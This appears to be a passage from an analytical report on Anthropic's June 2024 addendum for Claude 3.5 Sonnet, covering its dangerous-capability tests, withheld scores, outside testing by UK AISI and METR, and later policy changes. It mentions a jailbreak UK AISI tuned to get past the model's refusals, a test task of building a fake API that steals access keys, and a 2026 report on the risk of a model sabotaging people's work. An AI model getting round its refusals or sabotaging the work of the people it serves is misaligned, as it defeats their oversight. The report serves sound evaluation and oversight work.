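A high score is harder to interpret, because a model could do well on the coding test and still be unable to replicate. Fixing a bug does not require it to obtain money, deceive anyone or avoid being shut down. The June model solved 64% of the problems on the similar internal test, which is too high to rule out dangerous autonomy by arguing that it lacked the basic skill. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on Anthropic's threshold and the reasons for it, neither of which Anthropic published. The cybersecurity tests covered some of the hacking skills in the old tasks, but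 nothing in the addendum suggests that the new tests covered gaining resources or deceiving people.

### From "below the thresholds" to "does not pose risk"

Anthropic found that the June model "did not exceed our safety thresholds". It also wrote that ASL-2 indicates that the model "does not pose risk of catastrophic harm", a much stronger claim. The second claim follows from the first only if the tests covered every serious route to catastrophe, the thresholds were well below the danger level, the tests brought out nearly all of the model's ability, and nobody would make the model much more capable after its release.

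Anthropic had expressed doubts about several of these assumptions. In the RSP, it wrote that it did not expect its tests to be comprehensive, and that it had concentrated on the dangers most likely to appear first. It also said that experts disagreed about which capabilities matter and how much extra risk is meaningful. In May 2024, Anthropic conceded that fixing thresholds in advance may make them "somewhat crude or arbitrary".

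It also wrote in May that testers can never guarantee that they have elicited all of a model's relevant abilities. METR (2024), a research group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published guidelines on the minimum effort testers should make. It recommended at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent. It also recommended that the model be able to reason in writing, use a command line and manage tasks too long for its context window. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses. Anthropic did not give enough detail in the addendum to judge whether its tests met these recommendations.

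Even a thorough test can become outdated, because better fine-tuning or scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) could make a released model much more dangerous over time. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* makes this point and suggests that developers forecast such improvements and monitor for them. The quarterly tests in the RSP were a form of monitoring. Anthropic had also committed to stop offering a released model to new customers if it later found that the model could pass the dangerous-capability tests.

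Anthropic was more careful in March about what its tests could prove. It wrote that they showed "no indicators of catastrophic risk" from the Claude 3 models, but that the results "do not comprehensively rule out risk". The June addendum left out this general warning, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more capable. It kept a narrower one, that hedged answers might hide some ability.

The approach still had strengths. Anthropic tested a model that it believed its policy did not oblige it to test, and it planned its response in advance. It also set the thresholds before testing, which made a bad result harder to explain away under pressure to release. Anthropic had given this reason for setting them early in May. The thresholds were intended to be cautious, so crossing one would not have meant that the model was dangerous.

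Anthropic did not spell out another argument for ASL-2 in the addendum. Opus had stayed below its warning lines, and the June model was less than four times beyond Opus in effective compute, which is within the RSP's sixfold safety margin. If that margin was as wide as intended, the June model was below the level of concern whatever the new tests showed. But measures of effective compute can miss some gains, and Anthropic said in October that its tests in one area had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold margin. The argument makes ASL-2 more plausible but does not prove that the risk was zero.

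## What the addendum left unreported, and what came out later

The addendum left out the results of Anthropic's own risk tests, the findings of outside testers, and updates on several topics from the Claude 3 model card. Some of this information came out later, mostly because other organisations compared newer models with the June model.

### The missing results

Anthropic published no scores from its CBRN, cybersecurity and autonomy tests, and no values for the thresholds of concern. It also left out how many questions and tasks it used, how many people took part in its tests with non-experts, and how often the model refused dangerous requests. It said only that effective compute had risen less than fourfold since Opus, which could mean 1.2 times or 3.9 times.

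Without these numbers, outsiders can't tell how close the model came to a threshold. Suppose a model scores 40% on a test with a threshold of 50%. With ten tasks, the standard error is about 15 points, and a slightly different set of tasks could easily have put the model above the threshold. With 500 tasks, the standard error is about two points, and the result is fairly secure. In both cases, Anthropic could truthfully say that the model did not exceed the threshold.

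The older card also covers several topics on which Anthropic gave no new results in June, or only indirect ones.

| Topic | In the Claude 3 card | Closest evidence in the addendum |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Opus answered 46.5% of 100 obscure questions correctly | Human ratings for honesty |
| Red-teaming with images | Opus responded harmlessly to 370 of 378 prompts, Claude 3 Sonnet to 375 | None |
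| Discrimination | Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet scored about the same as Claude 2.1 | None |
| Stereotypes (BBQ) | Results for all three Claude 3 models | None |
| Knowledge in other languages | Opus scored 79.1% on a multilingual version of MMLU | Multilingual mathematics, human ratings |
| Elections | Policies, tests in development, voting information | None |
| Training data | Types of source, cutoff of August 2023 | None |

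Some of this material could carry over to a new model. The elections section mostly describes Anthropic's work as a company, and nothing suggests that this work stopped in June. The discrimination and BBQ results, however, apply only to the models tested, because new training can change them. For discrimination, Anthropic had asked the Claude 3 models for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient should receive a kidney, and measured how the answer shifted with the person's age, gender and race. BBQ is a multiple-choice test in which some questions lack the information needed for an answer, and a model shows bias if it answers those with a stereotype instead of choosing "unknown".

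The omission on images is the most awkward, because better vision was one of the June model's main selling points. In March, Anthropic's testers had talked with the models about images and topics such as fraud, weapons and extremism. They found that the models repeatedly misread images and sometimes failed to notice that an image was harmful, especially when innocent-looking text came with it. A model with better vision might misread fewer images, but it could also be more useful to someone with a harmful request.

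The honesty ratings only partly replace the factual accuracy test, because a win rate combines the effects of knowing more and guessing less. The test made it possible to tell them apart by counting correct answers, wrong answers and admissions of ignorance separately.

In the October addendum, Anthropic described red-teaming across fourteen policy areas and six languages. It said the upgraded model's rates of harmful responses were "similar to, but slightly improved over" those of the June model. It did not publish the rates for either model.

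### Outside testing and the dispute over access

Two organisations outside Anthropic examined the June model before or around its release. The UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested a near-final version and shared its results with its US counterpart under an agreement between the two institutes. METR did what Anthropic called "an initial exploration" of abilities relevant to autonomy. Anthropic did not report what either organisation found, how long they had for testing, whether they could use a version without safeguards, or whether their findings influenced the decision to release the model.

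On launch day Zach Stein-Perlman (2024), a writer on AI safety, criticised this arrangement in a forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. He inferred that UK AISI had received only "maximally shallow access", because he expected Anthropic to mention any deeper access it had granted, and because Anthropic had described its techniques for getting answers without refusals as internal. He noted that Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. He considered shallow testing better than nothing, but feared it would miss dangerous abilities that users would eventually find with more time and newer techniques.

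The inference is plausible but not strong. Companies don't always disclose the terms they give to testers, and a technique developed internally could still have been shared, or the institute could have had its own. In November 2024 the US AISI and UK AISI published a joint pre-deployment test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, comparing it with the June model. By then UK AISI had developed its own technique, a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's refusals) tuned on the June model. It worked on most of the harmful requests and did not noticeably lower the model's score on science questions. With such a prompt, testers can measure much of a model's ability without special access. The report does not establish whether UK AISI had it before the June release.

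The same report supports Stein-Perlman's more general worry. The institutes wrote that they had tested the upgraded model for a limited period, and that users would probably find further ways to improve its performance and get past its safeguards.

Anthropic gave no reason in the addendum for leaving out the scores and the terms of access. In October 2024, it described its policy as releasing key information about evaluations but "not including sensitive details".

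There are good reasons to keep some details secret. A published set of questions about weapons could teach people something dangerous, and developers could train later models on it, by accident or on purpose, which would spoil the test. METR withholds most of its tasks to prevent such training. UK AISI withheld all its findings on biology from the joint report.

But this argument justifies withholding questions much better than withholding scores. In the joint report the institutes gave cybersecurity scores by level of difficulty without publishing solutions or naming the jailbreaks, and Anthropic had published its thresholds for Opus in March. An attacker might learn from a biology score whether a model was worth using, so caution makes most sense there. Publishing the coding score used to test autonomy, or saying what access UK AISI had, seems less likely to have caused harm. Anthropic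 may have had commercial reasons to withhold the compute figure.

Stein-Perlman also complained that the release pushed the frontier of AI forward. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reportedly given the philanthropist Dustin Moskovitz the impression that the company would not "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Stein-Perlman acknowledged that this had never been a firm public commitment, and mainly wanted Anthropic to clarify what it had promised. Epoch AI ranks the June model first of the 60 models it tracked at the time, with 130 points on its capabilities index against 128 for GPT-4o and 126 for Opus. The two-point lead is small enough that whether the release "meaningfully" advanced the frontier is debatable.

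### The October 2024 compliance review

On 15 October 2024 Anthropic replaced the first version of its RSP and published a review of how well it had followed that version, in which it identified four shortfalls.

| Shortfall | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|
| A round of tests finished three days after the three-month interval | The teams used the time to improve elicitation |
| Anthropic changed the autonomy test without updating the policy, which on one reading it had to do | The new test was a better measure of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours |
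| Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques | The risk of substantially underestimating the model was low |
| The tests in one area were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold safety margin | Current methods could not predict the margin confidently, so Anthropic relied on observation and rough predictions |

The missing techniques included chain of thought and best-of-*N* (counting the best of several attempts), both standard by then. Anthropic had used chain of thought for most of the benchmark scores in the June addendum, so at least some of its benchmark tests drew out more of a model's ability than some of its tests for dangerous capabilities did.

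Anthropic did not name a model in the review, so the review may not describe the June tests. It attributed the first two shortfalls to "our most recent evaluations" and did not date the others. The changed autonomy test fits the June round, in which Anthropic had replaced the old tasks with software engineering. It would also fit a later round that used the same test, and another round was due by September under the three-month rule.

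In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic said all four shortfalls posed minimal risk, partly because the tests still showed its models were "sufficiently far from the thresholds". It did not say how far, and an internal report recorded the gaps in elicitation, so outsiders had to rely on the company's account of the most important point. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the review, since few outsiders could otherwise have known about the missing techniques.

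The new policy extended the testing interval to six months and resolved the ambiguity about changing the autonomy test. A week later, in the October addendum, Anthropic explained the software engineering test more clearly. It treated software engineering skills as a precursor to dangerous autonomy and considered the test sufficient to rule out ASL-3 abilities for now. It again published no risk-test scores or thresholds for either the June model or its replacement.

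### Later measurements of the June model

The joint report by the US AISI and UK AISI has many of the kinds of scores the addendum left out. The institutes ran the models as agents that could use tools and work in steps. The GPT-4o column refers to OpenAI's August 2024 version.

| Test | June model | Upgraded model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK cyber tasks, non-expert level, ten attempts | 82% | 90% | 52% |
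| UK cyber tasks, apprentice level, ten attempts | 29% | 36% | 0% |
| Cybench, one attempt | 25.3% | 26.5% | 19.0% |
| Cybench, ten attempts | 35% | 32.5% | 30% |
| UK software engineering tasks | 64% | 66% | 48% |
| UK general reasoning tasks | 29% | 47% | 35% |
| MLAgentBench | 46.2% | 57.3% | 22.5% |

In the rows marked "ten attempts", a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries. Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from professional competitions. The June model solved 14 of them at least once, one more than its replacement. Its success rate was ten percentage points higher with ten attempts than with one, which suggests how much a test can miss if it allows only one attempt.

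MLAgentBench measures how well a model improves machine-learning programs. The US institute used nine of the benchmark's tasks and scaled the scores so that 0% matched a simple starting solution and 100% matched the best human result. The report's summary gives the June model's score as 48%, but its detailed results give 46.2%.

For the UK cyber tasks, a "non-expert" has technical skills, such as a software engineer's, but knows little about security. An "apprentice" has one to three years' experience in security. All the models failed the three hardest tasks on finding and exploiting security flaws, which called for a practitioner or an expert. Anthropic's warning line for Opus had required success on expert tasks. The failures therefore fit its claim that the June model was below the danger level in cybersecurity, although three tasks are not much evidence.

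A less reassuring result came from the software engineering set, where UK AISI asked the models to build a fake copy of Anthropic's API that steals users' access keys. This closely resembles one of the five autonomy tasks that Anthropic had used for Opus and then dropped. Opus had passed only a simplified version, which didn't require registering a misspelled web domain and running the service there. The June model succeeded in half of its attempts at the UK version, well above the 10% that counted as a pass for Opus. The UK version may have been easier than Anthropic's full task, and UK AISI warned that technical faults might have distorted some results. Passing one task would not have put the June model over the old warning line, which required three of the five, but the result makes it harder to assume that the model would have stayed well below it.

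The report adds least on biology, where secrecy is easiest to justify. The US institute tested practical laboratory knowledge with multiple-choice questions and showed the June model's results only in charts. It did not test knowledge of biological weapons. The institutes cautioned that their results did not indicate whether any model was safe to release. They tested the public version of the June model, not the near-final version that UK AISI had examined before launch, so the report does not include UK AISI's original findings.

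METR later published its own evaluation of the June model and then used the model as a reference point. In METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), the dangerous autonomous abilities of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 were similar to those of the June model and below those of the October upgrade. METR found no significant evidence that DeepSeek-V3 went beyond existing models.

A METR team also found a way to express such abilities in units of human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, used 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, and timed skilled people on most of them. They then gave the tasks to AI models and fitted a curve to each model's results:

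*P*(success) = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *β* is how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model's time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

According to *AI Doubling Rate*, an online table of METR's data, the June model had a time horizon of 18.7 minutes, compared with 6.4 minutes for Opus and 9.2 for GPT-4o. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so the three and a half months between Opus and the June model would normally have brought a rise of about 40%. The June model's horizon was nearly three times as long as Opus's. Estimates for individual models are very uncertain, but this looks like a larger step than the addendum's word "incremental" suggests.

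The same figures broadly support the ASL-2 classification. Kwa and colleagues found that models succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks about one-fifth as long as their 50% horizon. If the June model followed this pattern, it would succeed roughly 17% of the time on tasks that take a person two hours and 6% on those that take eight, which is the range Anthropic set for its autonomy tasks. Both rates are far below the 50% needed for ASL-3, but possibly close to the 10% rate in the warning line for Opus. These estimates are rough because METR's tasks were not designed to match Anthropic's.

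Anthropic added a few benchmark scores in October. On TAU-bench, which simulates customer service, the June model resolved 62.6% of retail cases and 36.0% of airline cases. Opus resolved 45.1% and 34.5%, so the June model was only slightly ahead on the harder airline cases.

### What a comparable release discloses in 2026

The nearest equivalent to the June model in 2026 is Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic published a full system card for Sonnet 5, although other Claude models were more capable. It had published only an addendum for the June model, which was the most capable model it had released at the time.

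The policy has also changed since then. Version 3.0 of the RSP, which took effect in February 2026, introduced Risk Reports, in which Anthropic is to quantify the risk from all its deployed models. Under version 3.2, from April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can request outside reviews of these reports and must approve the reviewers. The first RSP had no comparable provision for outside review. Version 3.3, from May, refined the rules for updating an individual model's risk assessment between regular reports.

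The judgments have remained difficult even as reporting has become more detailed. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence and that doing so relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a version of its report on the risk that the model might sabotage people's work.
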